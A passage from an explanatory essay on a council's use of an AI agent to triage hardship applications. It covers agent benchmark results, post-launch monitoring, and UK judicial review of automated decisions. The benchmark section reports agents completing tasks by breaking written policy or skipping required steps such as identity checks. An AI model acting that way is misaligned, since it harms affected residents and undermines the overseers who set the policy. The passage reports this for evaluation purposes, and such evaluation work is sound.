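The nearest substitutes come from customer service. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer asks an agent to change a flight, return goods or fix a phone. The agent has a written company policy and tools that alter the customer's records. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) ran each task four times with GPT 5.4. The first two columns of figures give the model's success rate on a single run and the share of tasks it got right all four times. The last two split the single-run results into tasks where it had to avoid a forbidden change and tasks where it had to make a permitted one.

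| Area | Single run | All four runs | Forbidden change | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 46% | 87% | 43% |
| Retail | 80% | 60% | 93% | 79% |
| Telecom | 38% | 19% | 72% | 18% |

GPT 5.4 was much better at avoiding actions the policy prohibited than at completing those it allowed, though only seven of the retail tasks involved a forbidden change. Kang and colleagues also point out that an agent can break a policy by skipping a step, such as an identity check, even if the final result is permitted. The council's agent would make this kind of mistake if it sent an officer a file without asking for the missing bank statement.

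Newer models probably do better, but they are still inconsistent. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), an October test of agents that use business software, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, averaging 85.5% over three rounds, but it completed only 78.2% of tasks in all three. A resident gets one attempt, so the average describes her chances. The 78.2% figure indicates how many kinds of case the agent handles dependably.

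A high success rate can also include tasks the agent completed by breaking the rules. *XFlow* (2026) reports success and compliance separately on τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 56.1% of telecom tasks, but only 43.3% after the researchers excluded runs that broke the policy.

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuide, a system that turns a written policy into a flow chart. Before each reply, a second model checks where the agent is on the chart and gives it the next step. This raised the share of telecom tasks that GPT 5.4 got right in all four attempts from 19% to 61%. A council could use something similar for the duty to ask for missing documents. It would be riskier for exceptions, because a flow chart drawn from the policy has no branch for facts the policy does not mention.

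Some apparent failures are faults in the policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench and found that seven depended on gaps in the policy. For example, one clause bars changes to the cheapest tickets and another lets any passenger upgrade to a better cabin, but the policy does not specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of the seven tasks and 64.5% of the others, partly because the benchmark accepted only one reading of the policy. The τ³-bench revision allowed upgrading to change a flight in one task and prohibited it in another, but left the clause unchanged.

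Cao recommends checking the policy before writing the tests and accepting more than one answer where the policy allows it. This matters even more for a discretion, because the law itself allows more than one outcome. Tu and colleagues had lawyers write out two opposite kinds of wrong judgment for each criminal case. A council could ask its lawyers to do the same, and to describe a range of acceptable responses between the two wrong judgments.

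An agent can also follow a policy's wording and still get the wrong result. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) calls this "compliant but wrong". Its system lets an agent correct its interpretation from feedback during testing and keep notes for later use. On tasks with deliberate gaps in the policy, the system removed up to 82% of the difference in performance from an agent guided by a person. A council that adopted this method would have to check that the notes were no stricter than its published policy, just as it would have to check a prompt.

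In other cases, the agent lacks the facts it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that is told to send a folder to a named person but cannot see whether the policy allows that person to have it. The council's agent would have the same problem if an officer had promised the resident something by phone and the agent had no record of it. Testing the model more thoroughly would not help, but giving the agent access to the call notes might.

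### Testing after launch

A test result applies only to the version tested. The council should repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model, and when anyone changes the prompt, the policy or the documents the agent can search. It may not always know that the model has changed. In *CatchBench* (2026), a study of how early monitoring can detect an agent's failures, responses from OpenAI's models gave the name of the deployment but not a dated version. The council could ask for a contract term requiring the supplier to give notice of model changes, and run a small set of tests every week in case the supplier fails to do so.

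After an update, the council should check which cases the agent misses as well as how many. Suppose the old version missed 30 of the 300 exceptional test cases and the new one also misses 30. If they are the same 30, little has changed, but if 20 are new, the update has created a problem for people whose applications the agent used to handle correctly, perhaps those who write about debt instead of illness. The council should read those 20 cases before it lets the new version sort real applications.

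Random checks of real applications will not find many mistakes. In the example, the agent leaves 37,320 applications unflagged, and 80 of them, or about one in 470, are exceptional. An officer who checks 300 at random has a slightly better than even chance of finding none. Officers would work more efficiently if they concentrated on unflagged applications from people who fall outside a limit in the policy. If they read one in ten of those and find six that the agent should have flagged, the group probably contains about 60 such applications. They should still read some of the other unflagged applications, in case the agent has misread the figures.

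The council should also monitor how often officers depart from the policy. If officers grant half of the 720 exceptional applications that the agent flags each year, they will make an average of 30 exceptions a month. Chance alone would produce between about 20 and 40 in most months. If the number fell to eight just after a model update, the council would need to investigate. But the rate can also change for good reasons, such as a factory closure or a cold winter, and a steady rate does not prove that the right people are getting exceptions.

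A manager who sees these figures every month may start to treat 30 as a target. If it becomes a maximum, the thirty-first applicant with a good reason will lose because of when she applied. The council may take its budget into account, but it would fetter its discretion by refusing to consider her case because it had used up its exceptions. If 30 becomes a minimum, an officer who is three short at the end of the month has a reason to pay people whose circumstances do not justify it. Developers could make a similar mistake by adjusting the prompt until the agent flags exactly 2% of applications, because it might still flag the wrong ones.

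The council can reduce this risk by keeping the monthly rate out of the agent's prompt and out of officers' performance reviews. If exceptions fall from 30 to eight, the manager should have someone read that month's unflagged applications and refusals rather than tell officers to find 22 more exceptions.

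## What would a court make of a challenge to such an agent?

Suppose the council's agent failed to flag the resident's application, and an officer refused it after reading a summary that left out the funeral. The resident could ask the High Court for judicial review. *Decision making machines* (Lewin and Clapp, 2026), a presentation for public lawyers, lists fettering, unlawful delegation and the duty to give reasons among the issues that automated decisions raise. Fettering would be her best argument, because nobody with the power to decide considered her reason for an exception. But she would not yet know these facts, and would normally have only three months to discover them and start a claim.

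### Finding out about the agent

The refusal letter may not mention an agent. If software alone had decided her application, Article 22C would entitle her to information about the decision, but the council will probably say that an officer decided it. She could ask the council directly or make a request under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers any information a public body holds unless an exemption applies.

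These requests can take far longer than three months. *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) began in April 2022, when a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch asked DWP for its data protection risk assessments on using profiling, machine learning or AI against benefit fraud. DWP refused, then released redacted versions in February 2023. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals about such requests, decided the case in March 2026, nearly four years after the request.

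The tribunal criticised the five assessments for failing to distinguish risks to people's data from risks to DWP's own systems. It also found DWP's public statement on how it uses personal data inadequate in some respects. These failings strengthened the case for disclosure, and DWP withdrew some redactions during the hearing. But the tribunal let DWP withhold the rest, mainly because criminals could use the information to adapt their claims. The tribunal also noted that staff check the cases the software selects, and that most of the redacted text did not concern AI or bias.

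Disclosure under the Act is disclosure to the whole world, so the tribunal had to consider what fraudsters might learn. A council could likewise argue that fraudsters might learn from its agent's list of warning signs for fraud. It would have a weaker argument for withholding how the agent handles requests for exceptions, because under *Lumba* applicants are entitled to the information they need to argue their case.

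Other people have also struggled to get information. According to Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* (2026), a man who asked how DWP decides when to move people onto universal credit persuaded the tribunal that DWP held more information, but he did not get it because answering would have exceeded the Act's cost limit. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), a tax specialist asked HMRC about its use of language models in December 2023, and the tribunal did not rule until 2025. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, researchers at Public Law Project are now studying what claimants need to know about automated systems and how early they need to know it.

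### What the council must disclose

Before starting a claim, the resident's solicitor would normally write to the council to ask for an explanation. The resident would then need a judge's permission to proceed, and to get it she must show that her case is arguable.

In an ordinary civil trial, the parties usually have to disclose relevant documents, and their witnesses answer questions in court. Neither is usual in judicial review, where most cases depend on the law rather than disputed facts. Sales explains that courts have generally refused to order disclosure unless something suggests that the public body's evidence may be inaccurate. They rely instead on the duty of candour, which requires the body to explain the relevant facts fully to the court, including those that harm its case. A body that breaches this duty may have to pay costs.

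Candour works only if someone at the council knows what happened. The officer can honestly say that she considered everything on her screen, but she cannot say what the agent left out. To explain the refusal fully, the council would probably have to produce the agent's summary, the record of whether it flagged the application, and the prompt and model version in use that day. If the council deletes these records daily, as the Canadian immigration department does with records from Chinook, it may be unable to explain the refusal at all.

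Lawyers disagree about when the duty begins. In his November 2025 lecture, Sales suggested that it should apply before the claim starts if the case concerns an automated system, because a claimant may need to know how the system works to show an arguable case. He also expects courts to need more expert evidence, and perhaps to let each side question the other's experts. If the supplier objects that its code is commercially sensitive, the court could limit access to a small group, as courts do in intellectual property cases.

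An expert may need to run the system as well as read about it. In *Eisai* (2008), a drug company challenged guidance on its Alzheimer's drug issued by NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments. NICE had used a spreadsheet model to assess whether the drug was worth its cost, but gave the company only a version it could not run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to provide a working version, so that the company could test how much the results depended on the model's assumptions.

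The resident's expert could do something similar by submitting her application to the agent with and without the mention of the funeral. However, *Eisai* concerned a consultation on national guidance, and a court might think such access excessive in a dispute about £400, especially if the summary already shows the omission. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model that processed her letter.

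The three months run from when the grounds for the claim first arose, and even within that period a claimant must act promptly. Courts can extend the limit in the interests of justice, and Sales thinks they should be more willing to do so for automated systems, because outsiders need time to gather evidence about them. The resident may not need much longer to challenge her own refusal, since she knows what she wrote and can see whether the council's reasons ignore it. A welfare adviser who notices the same omission in thirty refusals over a year would need an extension much more than she would.

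### Who has to explain the mistake?

A claimant normally has to prove that the public body acted unlawfully. Sales suggests moving part of this burden to the authority because it holds the information. If there are signs of a wider fault in an automated system, the authority might have to explain how the system works and what results it produces, beyond the claimant's own case. Sales compares this with a Privy Council case in which a group opposing a development said that it could not afford to provide security for costs, but lost that argument because it had not revealed whether its supporters could pay.

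Lectures do not bind courts, but equality law already requires authorities to investigate whether their own software is biased. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the police used cameras to compare faces in crowds with a watchlist. Nobody had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought that relying on this lack of evidence "put the cart before the horse", because the Equality Act 2010 required the force itself to investigate the possibility.

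The force pointed out that two people, including a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The Court of Appeal held that this did not satisfy the duty, since people make mistakes too and the force still knew nothing about possible bias in the software. The force also had figures on 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. Almost all the people wrongly matched were white, and an officer reported seeing no racial bias. But he did not know the ethnicity of the people who had passed the cameras without causing an alert, so he could not compare error rates between groups.

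The supplier's evidence did not help the force either. An executive said that the training data included a wide range of ethnicities, but the company would not release the details. The judges accepted that it might have good commercial reasons to withhold them. The force still had to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was not unacceptably biased, and it had never tried to do so. The judges added that this duty applies just as much while software is being trialled.

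A council that studied only the applications its agent flagged would repeat the officer's mistake, because it would leave out everyone the agent missed. *Bridges* would be most useful to the resident if the agent tended to overlook reasons in letters from disabled people or from particular ethnic groups. It does not require a council to check whether its agent overlooks a funeral given as a reason. If the council had not checked for this, she would have to rely on *Tameside* and argue that no reasonable council would use such an agent without finding out how often it overlooks reasons for an exception.

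### One refusal or the whole system

The resident could also argue that the council's whole way of using the agent is unlawful. Winning that argument could help everyone whose letter the agent missed, but it is much harder than winning a challenge to a single refusal.

The leading case is *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021). The claimant, a convicted child sex offender, challenged Home Office guidance to the police on telling the public about such offenders. The guidance reminded officers to consider hearing from the offender before telling anyone. He argued that it should also have explained when the law required them to do so. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected his claim in a judgment by Lord Sales and Lord Burnett.

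The UK Supreme Court asked whether the policy would "authorise or approve unlawful conduct by those to whom it is directed". A court compares what the law requires with what the policy instructs people to do. A policy is unlawful if it can be seen at the outset that its requirements will lead to unlawful treatment in a "material and identifiable number of cases". It need not explain the law in full, and it is not unlawful just because some people will apply it badly.

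If the council instructed its agent to leave letters from people with more than £1,000 out of its summaries, and officers based their decisions on those summaries, the system would almost certainly fail this test. If the prompt required the agent to pass on every reason for an exception, the system would probably pass, even if the agent sometimes missed one.

A prompt that sets out every step but none for exceptions is harder to assess. The UK Supreme Court thought that an earlier version of the police guidance had been unlawful because it appeared to set out a complete procedure but omitted the step of hearing from the person. It added that courts may more readily read a minister's guidance to their own staff as a full account of the law, because staff are expected to follow it rather than seek their own legal advice. An agent is even less able to seek advice, so a court might accept a one-line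 savings limit in guidance to officers, as *West Berkshire* would allow, but not in a prompt.

The judges refused to ask whether a policy creates an "unacceptable risk" of unfairness. They saw no principled way to decide how much risk is unacceptable, and thought courts poorly equipped for the statistical analysis required. They also wanted a test that works as soon as a body issues its policy, before anyone has data on the results. They again rejected a risk-based test in a companion case about judging the age of asylum seekers, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *R(BF(Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), from barristers who acted for the Home Secretary.

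A court can still find a system unlawful without statistical evidence if the system's rules make unfairness inevitable. In *Detention Action* (2015), the Court of Appeal struck down a fast-track timetable for asylum appeals because it was bound to deny many people a fair chance to present their cases, and the rules gave judges too little scope to take cases off the fast track. The UK Supreme Court agreed with that result in *R (A)*. A council that allowed officers three minutes for every application marked "likely ineligible", however long the letter, could lose on the same reasoning.

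### What would a 99% pass rate prove?

Suppose the council defends its agent by citing a test in which the agent flagged 297 of 300 exceptional applications, or 99%. If the hardship fund receives 800 exceptional applications a year and the agent's true rate is 99%, it would miss about eight people a year. Three misses in 300 are also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2.6%, which would be about 20 people a year.

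The test would prove very little in a challenge to one refusal. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *R (A)* that a person whom a public body has treated unfairly is entitled to redress, whether or not a policy caused the unfairness. If the agent missed the resident's letter and the officer never saw it, the resident has a case even if the agent was right about the other 792 people.

The pass rate might matter if the records were missing and the court had to infer what had happened. But 1% would be the wrong figure, because people who bring claims come from the refused group. Suppose officers grant half of the 792 applications that the agent flags and refuse all eight that it misses. The agent then missed eight of the 404 refused applications, or about 2%. A letter that ignored the main argument would make an omission even more likely.

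In a challenge to the whole system, the court would look at what the council has instructed the agent and its officers to do, so the test would not prove that the system is lawful. A rule that officers must ignore every letter from a hostel would be unlawful even if only 1% of applicants lived in one. For the same reason, the resident could not win just by showing that the agent misses 10% of exceptional applications. She would have a better argument if she could show whose applications it misses. For example, if the council knew that the agent could not read handwriting and still let officers decide handwritten applications from summaries, it could identify in advance a group whose reasons nobody would consider.

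The test would most help a council accused of failing to investigate its software, because it shows that the council asked a sensible question and got an answer. But an overall figure of 99% would not satisfy *Bridges* if the council had never compared the results for different ethnic groups or for disabled applicants.

### Should courts defer to an audited system?

Some scholars would give test results more weight. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes "deference to audit" for American courts. Judges would check that an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than defer to the agency's expertise. Each agency would keep a dossier on what a model is for, how the agency evaluates and monitors it, and which version is in use. An update that changed the model enough to amount to amending a rule would require a new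 legal process.

Audits are attractive mainly because one audit can cover many decisions. An auditor who examines 300 files may find a pattern that no single claimant could see and that a judge would miss in the resident's file alone. Caputo also argues that American courts have come to check procedure instead of the substance of decisions, and that audits could give them something more informative to review.

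The objection is that judicial review concerns the individual case. The resident is asking whether the council considered what she wrote, and an audit cannot show whether it did. If judges deferred to a 99% result, the eight people the agent missed would find it hardest to get a remedy, because the council could point to its good record with everyone else. An audit also covers only the faults that the auditors thought to look for. English courts would also struggle to justify approving a policy on statistical evidence when they will not condemn one on that basis.

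The proposal is better suited to assessing the system than to deciding one person's case. A good audit could reasonably persuade a judge that a council had made proper inquiries before using its agent, or that the council should be allowed to keep using it while correcting a fault. But the audit should not stop the resident from getting her own refusal set aside. The dossier would still help her, because it would record which model and instructions the council was using when it refused her.

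### A fault that the council knows about

Public bodies may also have to correct software that they know is producing arbitrary results. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), four working mothers challenged how DWP calculates universal credit, which it bases on the wages a person receives in each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady, earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day. Her assessment period began on the last day of the month. When that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early, so DWP counted two wages in one period and none in the next.

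Her benefit therefore rose and fell sharply, and she also lost money permanently. In 2018, parents could earn £192 a month before DWP reduced their benefit by 63p for every further pound. In a month without wages, Ms Johnson could not use that allowance, which cost her 63% of £192, or about £121. In a year like 2018, with four such months, she would lose about £484.

DWP argued that universal credit depended on automatic calculation. One official estimated that changing the computer system would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take about an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose did not accept that it was impossible to program the system to recognise a wage paid early, since DWP had already amended the rules many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". The problem was predictable, might affect 85,000 claimants, and discouraged people from working,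 which universal credit was meant to encourage. The Court of Appeal held that DWP's refusal to solve it was irrational.

The fault in *Johnson* lay in the design of the scheme, not in fettering. CPAG's *UC and 'double payment' of wages* explains that DWP had applied its regulations correctly. But the case shows that judges will examine a claim that software is too difficult to change. A council would find that claim even harder to make about an agent if it could correct the fault by rewriting a paragraph of the prompt, although it would also have to repeat its tests. If tests showed that the agent regularly overlooked letters about debt, and the council did nothing for a year, a claimant could argue that its inaction was irrational. An occasional mistake with no pattern would not be enough.

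### What could the resident win?

Even if the resident proves that the refusal was unlawful, the court might not set it aside. Since 2015, courts in England and Wales have generally had to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake. The council might argue that it would have refused her anyway because a separate fund pays for funerals. It would need good evidence that this was its normal approach, or the court might suspect that the council had found the reason after she sued.

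A successful challenge to the system might produce only a declaration that the council acted unlawfully. In *Bridges*, the parties agreed that the court need do no more than make a declaration. In *Johnson*, the order declared the calculation method "irrational and unlawful", as the Upper Tribunal (2023) later recorded. A minister told Parliament that the judgment set no deadline for a solution, according to Parallel Parliament. By December 2020 the government had changed the law so that DWP could move a wage into another assessment period in future cases. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), the tribunal set aside four decisions from 2020 about one claimant, including two that DWP had made before the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Johnson*.

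If an agent has made the same mistake for two years, thousands of earlier refusals may also be unlawful. Sales notes that judges have insisted on obeying the law "even if chaos should result", but he found it hard to identify a case where a court ordered a remedy it expected to cause chaos. He suggests orders that do justice to the claimant and give the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system. The Administrative Court, the part of the High Court that hears judicial reviews, has no formal process for examining many claims about one algorithm together. Sales proposes test cases or group litigation.

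Perhaps few of these questions will reach a judge. A council can end a dispute about £400 cheaply by deciding the application again, and the Home Office withdrew its visa streaming tool before the court could rule on it. In *Judicial Review of AI in UK Government*, Tomlinson and Thomas (2025) see two risks in having so few judgments. Public bodies may adopt systems widely and later discover that they are unlawful, or may depend so heavily on systems of doubtful legality that courts face a very awkward choice when a case arrives.

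Tomlinson and Thomas think flexible remedies and ways of resolving complaints outside court could help. The resident could complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, for example, without having to prove a legal error. But the Ombudsman cannot set a precedent, so even a successful complaint would leave other councils unsure whether their own agents are lawful.
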